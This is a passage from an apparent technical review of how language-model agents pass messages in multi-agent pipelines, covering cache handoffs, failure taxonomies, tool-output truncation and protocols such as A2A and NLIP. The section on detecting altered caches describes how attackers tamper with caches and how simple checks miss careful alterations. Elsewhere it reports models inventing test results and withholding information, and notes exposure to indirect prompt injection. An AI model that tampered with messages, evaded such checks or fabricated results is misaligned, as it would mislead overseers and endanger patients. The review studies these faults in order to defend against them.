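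Prose is the easiest to read, but it can give a false sense of understanding, as with the supply-chain explanation for Boeing's costs in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. A record may omit reasons, which is less misleading than inventing them, but a doctor who sees only "stop medicine: yes" cannot tell whether the model took the late blood sample into account.

Sharing an internal state avoids paraphrase, but a reviewer can make little use of the state without a reliable way to interpret it. Zou and colleagues provide a debug mode that converts the internal steps into readable text, but this text is also model output, and someone would have to test whether it describes the state accurately. They also found that the internal steps occupy much the same region of the model's numerical space as ordinary text. This suggests that the steps resemble language in general, but it does not show what any one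 message means.

Even a perfect translation of a message would show only what the sender passed on, not how the receiver used it. On the ordinary test questions, the solver performed equally well whether it received the right cache, a complete record of the other models' computation, or the wrong one. A reviewer who translated the right cache could have found a sensible plan in it and wrongly concluded that the plan produced the answer.

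The replacement test can be used on messages in any form, not just caches. A designer gives the receiver a message from another case and checks whether its answer changes. If the prescribing model makes the same decision with another patient's potassium result, the message probably played no part in the decision. The test works even when nobody can read the message, but it does not show which part of the content mattered.

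### Detecting altered caches

Tampering is also harder to notice when nobody can read the message. In Brito and Baquero's system, each specialist sends a short readable statement along with its cache. A verifier reads the statements, while the coordinator uses the caches. When the researchers altered a cache but not its statement, the verifier missed the change because it had no access to the cache. Crude alterations reduced the coordinator's accuracy to almost zero.

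A check for values of unusual size caught the crude alterations but missed more careful ones, which cut accuracy from 32% to 8%.

Brito and Baquero had more success with a cryptographic code, which works much like a digital signature but uses a secret key that sender and receiver share. The code covers the specialist's identity, the session, the model, the readable statement and a digest of the cache. If any of them changes on the way, the code no longer matches. The receiver accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. When it discarded the rejected caches, accuracy returned to 33.8%, the same as without an attack.

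The mathematics predicts a perfect score, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. Like a signature, the code does not show that the content is correct. If an attacker controls the specialist, the altered cache will still have a valid code.

In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) watermark the cache by making small changes to its keys and values before each handoff. The pattern of changes depends on a secret key and on the input, and a verification program with the same secret key checks for it. In 1,500 handoffs, the program detected every altered cache and raised no false alarms. It also identified all 17 altered layers in a 36-layer model and flagged none of the 19 untouched ones. The watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy on GSM8K, which was 92.4% with it and 92.0% without.

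KVMARK's pattern remains in the cache as later models add to it, so the program can trace a problem back through several handoffs between models. A separate code for each message could do the same only if it were sent along with the cache. KVMARK also treats lossy compression as tampering, so a pipeline could not use such compression on a cache between marking and checking it.

Beheshti and Xu present the watermark as a defence against specialists that an attacker controls, arguing that nobody can produce a valid mark without the secret key. But each specialist holds its own key, so an attacker who controls one could mark an altered cache correctly. They acknowledge that checking the marks of earlier models only partly solves this problem.

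### Combining text with internal states

Most designers would prefer to have both speed and oversight. According to Liu, the field is moving towards hybrid pipelines that use internal states for intermediate steps and text for final answers and justifications. The result is readable, but a reviewer still cannot see where an error arose.

Brito and Baquero send text and a cache together, which gives the reviewer something to read at every hop, but nothing ensures that the two agree. A laboratory model could write "potassium 6.1, not repeated" while the prescribing model acts on something else in the cache, and the log would show only the sentence. The cryptographic code covers both parts, so it proves that they were sent together and haven't been changed since, but not that they mean the same thing.

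A safer design would not rely on the cache alone for anything that needs to be checked. The patient number, potassium value and report identifier could go in a record, and software could compare any proposed change of medicine with that record before carrying it out. The cache would then help the model work through long background material. An error in the cache could still lead to a poor recommendation, but not to an action that breaks a rule.

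Sometimes a message that looks unreadable is mostly text. Rossi and colleagues describe CacheBack's messages as not human-readable, because their experiments sent every selected position as a list of numbers. They also describe a second encoding, which sends ordinary token numbers for positions from the source articles and lists of numbers only for the internal reasoning steps. Over 50 tasks, the second encoding made the messages 75 times smaller. That reduction is possible only if at least 98% of the selected positions were ordinary tokens. A reviewer could therefore read nearly all of a message in this encoding as excerpts from the articles, and a program could find each excerpt in its source.

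## Observations of working pipelines

In a controlled experiment, the researcher chooses the messages and keeps the task fixed. A complete system has other sources of error, such as software that shortens tool results before a model reads them. Logs of complete systems show which faults occur in practice, but rarely whether the form of the messages caused them.

### A taxonomy of failed runs

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for running teams of models. Each trace logs the messages, tool calls and results of one run. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and general assistance. The models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which are now well behind the best systems.

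Expert annotators first studied 150 traces without a fixed list of labels and sorted the failures they found into 14 kinds. They then labelled sample traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 labelled the full collection, and its kappa against the human labels was 0.77.

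The 14 kinds fall into three categories:

- *System design issues* (44.2%) include models that disobey the task, repeat finished steps or fail to recognise when to stop.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* (32.3%) includes models that withhold information, ignore each other or drift from the task.
- *Task verification* (23.5%) covers runs that end too early and checks that are missing, incomplete or wrong.

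These are shares of all labelled failures, and one run can have several. The categories ranked in the same order in a subset of 210 traces, with shares of 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3%.

### Failures that a schema could prevent

Cemri and colleagues did not test message schemas. The last column below is therefore a judgement, based on what a schema lets software do.

| Failure | Share | What a schema could do |
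|---|---|---|
| Repeats a finished step | 15.7% | Step numbers let a program notice the repeat |
| Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% | Nothing, since both can be valid |
| Fails to recognise when to stop | 12.4% | A status field lets software end the run, if the model fills it in correctly |
| Checks the work wrongly | 9.1% | Nothing, since the field would hold the wrong verdict |
| Skips all or part of a check | 8.2% | Software can refuse work with no recorded check |
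| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | A required field exposes a missing value |
| Ignores another model's input | 1.9% | A log proves delivery but not use |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | A required field prompts the sender for it |

Required fields directly address only the failures to ask and to share, which make up about 8% of all failures. Including repeated steps, missed endings and skipped checks raises the share to 44%. But the program that reads the field does most to prevent these additional failures, and it might get the same information from its own log.

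In one published example, a supervisor model tries to log in to a phone app with the wrong kind of user name. The specialist for that app has found that the name must be a phone number, but does not report this, and the supervisor does not request it. A mandatory field for login requirements would have helped, but the designer would have had to anticipate the problem. A general field for "requirements discovered" would cover more cases, but would leave the specialist to judge what belongs in it.

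HyperAgent, one of the seven frameworks, already used messages with separate fields for background and the request, but its runs still failed. Cemri and colleagues argue that better communication protocols are often not enough to fix misalignment, because a model also has to work out what the others need to know. This agrees with the hidden-profile experiments, in which models did not mention relevant facts they had.

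Verification is hard to enforce with message fields for a similar reason. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. A schema could require an evidence field, but a paragraph with no substance would satisfy it.

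A required format can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first lists the members of a team in a set format. With Qwen2.5-14B, formatting errors accounted for 57% of AgentVerse's failures on a mathematics benchmark and 53% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Constrained decoding could prevent many of these errors.

### One diagnostic run, stage by stage

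Information can also disappear before any model can pass it on. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that finds faults by reading logs of Linux activity. The *harness*, which is the code around the model, runs its tools and assembles its prompts.

In one run, the agent had to diagnose a real deployment of 21 containers, which are isolated packages of running software. Someone had limited the processor time of one container. That container was already running when the log began, so evidence about it appeared only in the second of a tool's two lists. The path from the tool to the final verdict has five stages, and the rates for stages two to four come from other runs of the same harness.

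1. **From production to delivery.** The tool returned 33,370 characters of JSON, and the harness kept the first 6,000. The model received 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second. The cut also left the JSON invalid. All the evidence from the second list was gone.
2. **From delivery to action.** The agent divides its investigation among workers, each with a limited number of turns. Of 554 workers, 51% stopped at exactly the limit. This destroys no evidence, but it cuts work short, so some findings never come into existence.
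3. **From action to retention.** The harness resends a worker's history at each turn and drops the oldest part when it grows too long. In a single comparison, raising the limit from 80,000 to 150,000 characters increased token use from 303,000 to 545,000. Sehgal and colleagues count this as a cost and not a loss.
4. **From retention to transfer.** Each worker must choose to report its findings to the stage that writes the verdict. Of the 554 workers, 98 passed on nothing. Any calculation they had made was lost, and the next stage read their silence as "nothing found".
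5. **From one run to the next.** The researchers deliberately kept nothing, so that each run would be independent.

The fourth stage has the same ambiguity as `"checked": false` in the potassium record. A required status field with separate values for "searched, found nothing" and "did not finish" would remove the ambiguity.

Across 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, and every cut result became invalid JSON. Lack of space did not cause the cuts, since the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window. Within the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%, because of their positions in the text. The amount of damage depends on the workload. In a separate replay of 864 recorded results, the same cutting rule affected only 2.5%.

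A program can easily shorten JSON by dropping whole records, as the repaired harness did, and the rest stays valid. Two of the seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues surveyed cut tool output by position. One kept only the front of a result, and the other deleted the middle.

### Lost evidence and wrong answers

Accuracy in the 720 runs matched the pattern of deletion. The agent found 40 to 55 of every 60 faults whose evidence was in the early list, and 0 to 24 of every 60 whose evidence was in the late list. This does not prove that deletion caused the difference, because the faults with evidence in the late list might also be harder to diagnose.

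Sehgal and colleagues therefore put the defect back into a repaired harness and kept the agent, model, tools and task the same. In one version they also reversed the order of the fields, so the cut deleted the list containing the culprit.

| Harness | Correct diagnoses | Median tool calls | Median calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 |
| Cut at a fixed length | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 |
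| Same cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 |

Contrary to the prediction, reversing the fields did not reduce accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the defect. The process at fault in these tests was the busiest in the log, so it appeared at the top of other tables the agent made. The agent found it that way instead, but needed 43% more tool calls.

The throttled container in the 21-container deployment produced far fewer events, about 1.4% of those recorded. There, the repaired agent named the right service in three of six runs, and the defective agent did so in none of five. If the cut made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the repaired agent would still occur about one time in eight. The experiments establish that the harness destroyed evidence and that the agent did more work as a result, but not how many wrong diagnoses the harness caused.

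### Valid tables with false contents

In a travel-booking product, the model received all the data and then changed it. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (ICML workshop, 2026), Hoang gave a model correct lists of flights and asked it only to present them. The study ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, for 200 trials. In three conditions, the model rewrote the list as a Markdown table, as JSON, or under a response schema that the provider's software enforces. In the fourth, software sent the original data to the user's screen without passing it through the model.

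The three rewritten forms were about equally accurate, each altering 11 to 13% of the table's cells. The errors included wrong times and shortened names, and some tables lacked rows. No error message appeared, since a record that lists an 08:40 flight as leaving at 09:40 is false but still valid. Enforcing the schema helped with the longest lists, where the other two forms failed, but took 1.5 times as long. Direct delivery was fully accurate because no model rewrote anything.

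Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, tested conversations in which a user narrows a list with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one design, the model keeps the full list in its prompt and writes a new table at each turn. In the other, software stores the list, the model turns the request into filter settings, and a program applies them. Both designs used Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same saved search results. Over 24 conversations, the results were fully correct in 45.7% of turns when the model wrote the tables and 92.3% when the program filtered the stored list.

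That strict scoring counts a table with one missing row as wrong. With partial credit for correct fields, the scores were 82.7% and 98.2%. Strict scoring suits this task better than it would suit a summary, because a traveller cannot choose a flight that the table leaves out.

The size of the table mattered most. When Hoang showed the model only the first rows of a fixed list, the model was right 83% of the time with five rows and 6% with 100. The stored list gave correct results in all 93 runs. Better models could handle longer tables: GPT-4o mini broke down before the table reached 10 rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right half the time with 198 rows. This helps explain why Zeng's strong relay copied so well, since its messages held twelve facts, while a table of 100 flights can hold over a thousand values.

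Checking rows individually would miss most of the errors. Of 99 failed turns in one set of tests, 96 contained almost entirely real data but the wrong set of flights. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights, then filtered that shortened table at the next turn and returned 45 flights instead of the correct 11. Comparing the number of rows with the tool's count would have caught the first mistake before the model filtered the incomplete table.

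The size of the gap is uncertain. Hoang's company runs the product, and the stored-list design uses the same program that calculates the right answers, so a fault in that program would count only against the other design. The two designs also differ in both who writes the table and where they keep the data. However, table size had an effect at the first filtering request, before any earlier mistake could carry over, so rewriting was itself harmful.

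### Passing a reference to a stored result

A pipeline can apply the same principle to handoffs by storing the result and passing on its address. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this in a working product. A lead agent plans a research question and creates subagents, which search in parallel and report back. For large outputs such as code, reports or data, the handoff goes as follows:

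1. The subagent uses a tool to save its work in shared storage.
2. It sends the lead agent a short reference to the saved item.
3. A later stage opens the item directly when it needs the contents.

The lead agent then doesn't need to copy the whole output, which saves tokens and avoids copying errors. The reference still has to describe the item so that the agent can use it, and that description carries the same risks as any summary. The stored item can also change after the handoff. A version number or digest in the message would let the receiver confirm that the item is unchanged.

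Models can still select the wrong data when they use references. In Hoang's stored-list design, 22 of the 26 failed turns came from wrong filter settings. The tables in those turns contained real flights, but they didn't match what the user had asked for. A reviewer can at least read the settings and compare them with the request, which takes less effort than checking 100 rows.

The account also covers messages from the lead agent to its subagents. Short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led one subagent to study the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. These could be four fields in a schema, or a paragraph can cover them.

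In a post, Anthropic reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on its internal research test. It also reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, so extra computation may account for much of the gain. The post compares whole systems and gives no separate measurement of what references contribute.

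### Documents and dialogue in software development

The choice between documents and conversation goes back to two early programming systems. In *MetaGPT* (2023), models take roles from a software company and pass each other requirements documents, designs, flowcharts and interface specifications. In *ChatDev* (2023), models in such roles exchange messages in pairs during design, coding and testing. A model can request missing details from its partner before answering, which is meant to reduce invented code.

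*MetaGPT* says that its structured outputs make successful code generation significantly more likely by reducing ambiguity. *ChatDev* says that natural language helps its models design a complete system. Each paper reports that its own system outperforms the other. However, the papers used different tasks and measures, and the systems differ in their roles, instructions and testing as well as in their messages, so neither result isolates the effect of structured outputs or natural language.

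Cemri and colleagues later compared MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT had fewer design and alignment failures, which is consistent with a benefit from documents. It had more verification failures, probably because ChatDev has separate phases for reviewing and testing. The comparison is more even than the original ones, but the two systems still differ in more than how their agents communicate.

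Documents and questions combine easily. One role can write a document for results that several later roles need, and those roles can ask about gaps its author did not foresee. Asking first can also shorten the answer, as it did with Chu and Shen's manuals.

### Reports and debates in a trading system

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a share-trading pipeline that combines structured messages with free-text debate. Four kinds of analyst write reports to a shared store, covering company accounts, public sentiment, news and price patterns. Two researchers read the reports and debate the case for and against buying in ordinary language. A facilitator picks the stronger side and records it as an entry in the store. A trader then makes a proposal, three risk managers debate it, and a fund manager decides.

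Xiao and colleagues chose reports to keep information from being gradually distorted over long conversations. The reports contain figures as well as findings and recommendations in prose, so they are closer to documents with fixed headings than to typed records. A minority view is most at risk of being lost in the facilitator's entry, because a later role that reads only this entry may miss the losing side's best evidence.

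In a simulation of trading from January to March 2024, the system gained 26.6% on Apple shares, while holding them lost 5.2%. The published table also compares the system with four mechanical trading rules on Apple and Google shares and three on Amazon shares, and the system beat them all. None of these rules used a language model, so the test cannot separate the benefit of structured reports from that of the debates, the data or the models.

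The returns are weak evidence. They cover one quarter, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the return relative to risk was higher than they expected, which they attribute to a period with few setbacks. The annual figure also looks wrong, because a gain of 26.6% every quarter would compound to about 157% a year, but the paper gives 30.5%.

Later work in finance has moved towards stricter comparisons and records. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, says that comparisons of trading performance need the same trade-execution rules and computing budgets. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) argues that the software around the agent must preserve the timing and provenance of data from step to step. Timing is particularly important in trading because a test that lets a model read news from after the trading date will produce misleadingly good results. *VST*, the only financial system here with a free-text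 run for comparison, found no advantage in returns from typed records.

### The best components in a clinical pipeline

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case of a pipeline whose parts scored well separately and badly together. The study used records of 2,400 real patients, each with one of four abdominal conditions. One specialist model requests examinations and tests, and a retrieval model fetches the results. A second specialist rates each laboratory value as high, normal or low, in JSON, and a third ranks the possible diagnoses.

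Bedi and colleagues tested eight models alone and picked the best at each job to form a "Best of Breed" team. They then ran this team and 25 others on 1,190 held-out cases.

| | Best of Breed | Most accurate team |
|---|---|---|
| Requests tests | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Interprets laboratory values | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Makes the diagnosis | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| Correct diagnoses | 67.7% | 77.4% |
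| Stopped without enough information | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Models from different families may have different communication styles, so that information gets lost or misread between them. The experiment does not isolate this effect, because it varied the models and kept the message format the same. The most accurate team also mixed two families. Teams with three different models tended to do worse, but there were only six such teams, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

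The way the first model was chosen offers a simpler explanation. The measure divided each model's coverage of the recommended tests by the number of tests it ordered, so it rewarded ordering few. Across all the systems, this ratio had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis. GPT-4o had the highest ratio, and then sometimes stopped before requesting a scan that the diagnosis needed.

The diagnosing model also had no way to send a message back to the first model. When it lacked information, it tried to order a test, which its role did not allow, then received no reply and invented the results. Best of Breed reports 165 cases of each fault. A "request" message, with software to deliver it to the first model, might have prevented many of these inventions. Better formatting of the first model's messages could not have supplied a scan that nobody had ordered.

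The gap of nearly ten points is partly due to selection, since the researchers picked the winner from 25 teams by its score on the same test cases. Teams with two models from one family and one from another had a median score of 74.7%, so a fairer estimate of the gap is about seven points, which is still a large loss for a team of supposedly better models.

Later work on other tasks also suggests that access to evidence matters more than the composition of the team. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. On questions that require combining several facts, giving the models a retrieval tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

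### The limits of traces and case reports

None of the three comparisons of domain systems varied only the message format. MetaGPT and ChatDev differ in almost every respect, TradingAgents was compared with mechanical rules, and the clinical teams used different models. Hoang's workshop study did present identical data in three formats, which performed about equally.

Failed traces alone also provide no baseline. If 30% of failed runs contain a vague message, the vagueness may be harmless, because successful runs may contain it just as often. Pitre and colleagues checked for this by labelling 500 successful debates, and 91.2% of them contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Persisting with a wrong view of the problem was much more common in failed debates (60%) than in successful ones (8%). That difference is partly circular,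 because a group that ends with the right answer has usually abandoned any wrong view along the way.

The published cases are not a random sample of pipelines. Researchers choose open frameworks because they can log them, and tasks with known answers because they can score them. A company can report only the faults it has noticed, and may wait until it has repaired them. The share of failures in each category of Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy therefore describes their collection of traces, and a hospital pipeline with current models could have a very different mix.

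Some losses don't appear in the usual log. If a harness records only the shortened tool result, a reviewer sees a model reasoning sensibly from incomplete data but can't see what was removed. Sehgal and colleagues could measure the damage because they had stored both the full and shortened results.

Scoring errors are a further risk, and researchers in two of these studies found errors in their own scoring. Sehgal and colleagues' first scoring program gave credit for any mention of the culprit, which raised one result from 2 out of 15 to 14 out of 15. In one group of Hoang's conversations, the rewriting model scored 59% and the stored list 52% against faulty reference answers. After the answers were corrected, the model scored 48% and the list 100%.

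Researchers could use saved runs to test the effect of message form directly. They could stop a recorded run at one handoff, write the same content as prose and as a record, and continue the run several times from each version. The models, earlier work and facts would be identical, so any consistent difference in the results would come from the form. Hoang's saved search results and Sehgal and colleagues' recorded tool outputs make part of this possible, but neither study replays a handoff between specialists in both forms.

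## Published standards and their use

Each pipeline in the previous section had one owner, who could change both ends of a handoff. When different organisations own the two models, neither organisation can rewrite the other's prompts, so they need a format that both accept. A published standard saves organisations from negotiating a new format for every pair of models.

### Messages that name an act

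The first such standards predate language models. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US defence research programme in the early 1990s. FIPA-ACL, the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, built on it. In both, every message begins with a *performative*, a word for the act that the sender performs by sending it. In FIPA-ACL, the potassium handoff could be:

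```
(inform
  :sender          lab-results-model
  :receiver        prescribing-model
  :content         "((= (potassium patient-4471) 6.1))"
  :language        fipa-sl
  :ontology        hospital-laboratory
  :conversation-id medicines-review-4471)
```

The opening word serves the same purpose as the message type in the JSON record. The language field specifies the notation used for the content, and the ontology field specifies a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "potassium".

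KQML at first described its acts informally, while FIPA defined each act by the sender's state of mind. To inform a receiver that p is true, the sender must believe p, must not already think that the receiver has a view on p, and must intend the receiver to come to believe p. A receiver that trusts the sender to follow the standard can therefore infer from the word "inform" that the sender believes p.

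Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge, two researchers on software agents, each objected in 1998 that an outsider cannot verify what an agent believes. A hospital cannot inspect the beliefs of another company's agent, so it cannot tell a proper "inform" from a lie or a fault. Singh proposed defining acts by public commitments instead of beliefs. The sender of an "inform" would be answerable for the truth of its content, and anyone who had the message and knew the facts could show a breach. The objection is stronger for language models, because even a model's owner has no settled way to determine what it believes.

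The vocabularies were a more practical obstacle. Both languages relied on handcrafted ontologies that were often too rigid for open-ended settings, according to *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Agents that had not agreed on a vocabulary, or had no access to it, could parse each other's messages but not interpret the content.

### What A2A fixes

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises much less of the meaning. Version 1.0, dated 12 March 2026, defines four main objects (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*). The table is based on the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

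| Object | What A2A fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card, a public description of an agent | Fields for its name, endpoints, login methods and skills | The prose that describes each skill, and whether it is accurate |
| Task, a unit of work | An identifier and a list of possible states | What the work is |
| Message, one turn of communication | An identifier, the sender's role and one or more parts | The wording, and the schema of any data |
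| Artifact, an output of a task | An identifier and one or more parts | The output's fields, units and sources |

In A2A, a *part* holds exactly one of text, raw bytes, a link to a file, or structured data. No field states whether a message informs or requests, so the receiver has to infer this from the content. The role field only distinguishes the client, which assigns the task, from the remote agent, which performs it.

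A2A is also designed for clients that cannot see the remote agent's memory, tools or plans. Software could put a KV cache in a part as raw bytes, but the client and agent would first have to share enough about their models to make the cache usable.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a hospital's prescribing system asks an outside laboratory's agent whether anyone has repeated patient 4471's potassium test.

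1. The prescribing system fetches the laboratory agent's card from a standard location on the laboratory's website. The card lists a skill for looking up results, the endpoints in order of preference, and the accepted ways to log in.
2. The system logs in and sends a message with one text part, which asks about the repeat test.
3. The laboratory agent creates a task, gives it an identifier and sets its state to "working".
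4. The agent finds several samples for this patient. It changes the state to "input required" and attaches a message that asks for the date of the first sample. The prescribing system replies with the date and the same task identifier.
5. The agent attaches an artifact with the result and sets the state to "completed".

The artifact could look like this:

```json
{
  "artifactId": "potassium-repeat-1",
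  "parts": [
    {
      "mediaType": "application/json",
      "data": {
        "test": "serum potassium",
        "value": 4.3,
        "unit": "mmol/L"
      }
    }
  ],
  "metadata": {
    "provenance": {
      "source_id": "lab-report-88340",
      "producer": "hospital-laboratory"
    }
  }
}
```

A2A defines the outer field names, such as "parts" and "data". The laboratory chose everything inside "data" and "metadata". It could instead have returned a text part containing the sentence "The repeat was 4.3."

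The rule that results belong in artifacts affects where a designer should put important facts. An agent need not store every message, and a client that loses its connection may miss some. If a laboratory agent mentioned a late sample only in a progress message, the client could receive the result without the warning.

The other rule is that a task in a final state ("completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected") accepts no further messages. To send a question about the result later, the prescribing system has to start a new task, whose message can refer to the old task by its identifier.

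### Prose in the parts and no field for provenance

The examples in the A2A specification are mostly prose, such as "Book me a flight". Even in its example of structured data, where a client asks for a list of support tickets and supplies a schema, the agent returns the list as JSON inside a text part. The receiving program must recognise the text as JSON and parse it, although A2A has a data part for structured data.

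Version 1.0 also has no standard field for provenance. Tasks, messages, parts and artifacts all have an optional metadata field that accepts any names and values. Organisations can agree on the contents of that field by writing an *extension*, which an agent lists on its card. One example in the specification is a citation extension that records a source's title, authors, address, access date and relevant text.

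If a client requests an extension that the agent does not support, the agent should normally ignore the extension and continue, so the client would receive an ordinary answer without provenance labels. A client that needs the labels should check the agent's card first and reject any artifact that lacks them.

A2A defines a signature for the agent card, which helps a client establish who published the card, but the standard fields of messages and artifacts don't include one.

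In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), engineer Rachel Neriya Schifter writes that provenance was the biggest gap her company, Eon, found when it put A2A into service. Eon sells a cloud data platform, and one of its agents might answer that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week. A2A delivered that answer without enough information for a second person to check the number, so Eon wrote its own extension. Eon was still using version 0.3, but the extension mechanism is the same in version 1.0.

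### Sending prose and translating at each end

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a standard from the industry body Ecma International, has the sender transmit natural language instead of schema-based messages. A model at the receiving end translates it into whatever structure the receiver uses.

Verma, Bertino and colleagues (2026) argued for natural language communication between agents in *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication*, a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft expired in August 2026 and was not an IETF standard.

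In their example, an agent registers its location with a directory. The agent stores a host name and a port number, while the directory stores a web address. The agent sends the sentence "I am running on host hostname on port 1430", and the directory's model converts it into an address. If the directory later switches to separate fields for host, port and protocol, the agents can keep sending the same sentence, whereas with a fixed schema every agent would need an update.

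The sentence in the example does not give the protocol, such as HTTP, that a web address needs, so the directory's model has to guess it or ask for it, both before and after the upgrade. Verma and colleagues want the IETF to specify which facts each kind of message must include, such as the owner of the agent and the provider of its security certificate. With NLIP, the two sides do not have to agree on the names and layout of fields, but they still have to agree on which facts to include.

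Translation requires a model to interpret the message at each end. Verma and colleagues compare this to the small functions that convert numbers between computers with different byte orders. Those functions are exact and reversible, but a language model can change or drop a value. If each of two translations preserved every value 99% of the time, and their errors were independent, about one exchange in fifty would contain an error.

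The draft recommends catching such errors by having the directory describe its new record in prose and send the description back to the agent, which compares it with its own data. This check could expose a wrong port number or a missing field, but it requires further translations. It would not reveal that the two sides were using the same word for different things.

Verma and colleagues report that NLIP added little or no overhead and often outperformed a traditional interface at registration, but they give no measurements. They discuss security in a single sentence, stating that the document should not affect the security of the internet. Yet unlike a parser for two fixed fields, a directory that uses a model to interpret text from strangers is exposed to indirect prompt injection.

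Translation is useful when formats change often and mistakes are easy to correct, such as in a search for an agent with a certain skill. It has little benefit for a potassium value, because the format is stable and an error could harm a patient.

### A valid field with two meanings

A schema can ensure that two systems agree on a message's syntax, so that both can parse it and find the same fields. The systems may still disagree on its meaning if they interpret the values in those fields differently.

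According to Eon's data, its customers' definitions of "active customer" can legitimately differ by team and region. Suppose a sales model sends `"active_customers": 312`, counting everyone with a current contract, but the receiving support model interprets the field as everyone who logged in this month. The value is a whole number in the right place, so it passes every syntax check, and the support model plans for the wrong number of people. The sentence "We have 312 active customers" would cause the same error. Including the definition would prevent it in either form.

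Eon sends the question to the agent that owns the definitions, and that agent works out the answer. It needs the user's identity because the right definition depends on the user's role. A2A has no standard field for this, so Eon put the identity inside the identifier that groups a conversation's messages. The workaround depends on Eon owning both the client and the server, and version 1.0 of A2A discourages clients from creating these identifiers unless it is clear how the server will process them.

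Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols on three layers: delivering messages, agreeing on their syntax, and agreeing on their meaning. They found increasingly mature support for delivery and syntax but little for meaning. If a user asks an agent to book a flight to Springfield, the protocols can deliver and parse the request but have no built-in way to settle whether the user means Illinois or Massachusetts. Developers handle such questions in prompts and custom code, which other organisations' agents do not share.

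This criticism is slightly too strong for A2A, which has an "input required" state that gives an agent a standard way to pause and ask for information. The specification's flight example uses this state to request the missing cities. But the harder part is noticing that "Springfield" is ambiguous, and A2A cannot make a model do that.

A2A's supporters describe its role inconsistently. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits it with "a common semantic model". In the same press release, Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls it "the syntactic layer" and looks forward to richer semantics. Muscariello's description fits the specification better, because A2A defines what "completed" means for a task but not what any field in the result means.

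Standards for particular fields can supply some of that meaning. For example, a hospital could send a laboratory result as a FHIR record in an A2A data part. A2A would handle delivery and the state of the task, and FHIR would define the result.

### Separating coordination from content

UpFormat, a proposal from the freelance marketplace Upwork, uses strict fields only for coordination. *From Black Box to Data Contract* (Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich, 2025) starts from an ambiguity in free text. A model that writes "I think this might need escalation" may be stuck, while one that writes "I'd suggest considering escalation" may have finished and be offering an optional next step. Many systems use a second model to decide between these readings, and that model can also be wrong.

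An UpFormat message has a field for the sender's status, with six permitted values that include "completed", "failed" and "needsHumanDecision". Other fields identify the message and the one it answers. The payload can be in any format, including prose.

Ordinary code, not the model, sets the state. In the published example, a model that searches for freelancers reports that it can proceed, with a confidence of 0.45. The code requires at least 0.5, so it overrides the model and sends the case to a person.

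The same prompt might be routed differently from one run to the next under this threshold, because its confidence score can vary, although Rajagopal and colleagues say the threshold makes routing consistent. In their own example, a prompt might score 0.45 in one run and go to a person, then score 0.52 in the next and not. Checking for a missing location or an invalid email address would give the code a more reliable basis for routing.

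UpFormat also lets each sender attach short descriptions of its fields. In the same example, one agent's "email" field is described as "contact address", and an email tool takes a "recipients" field described as "email addresses". The coordinating software uses the descriptions to match the two. This avoids the need for a shared ontology, but something still has to interpret the descriptions, and "contact address" could also mean a postal address. UpFormat makes the state of the work explicit but leaves much of the meaning to interpretation. Rajagopal and colleagues list an empirical evaluation as future work.

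### How widely organisations use A2A

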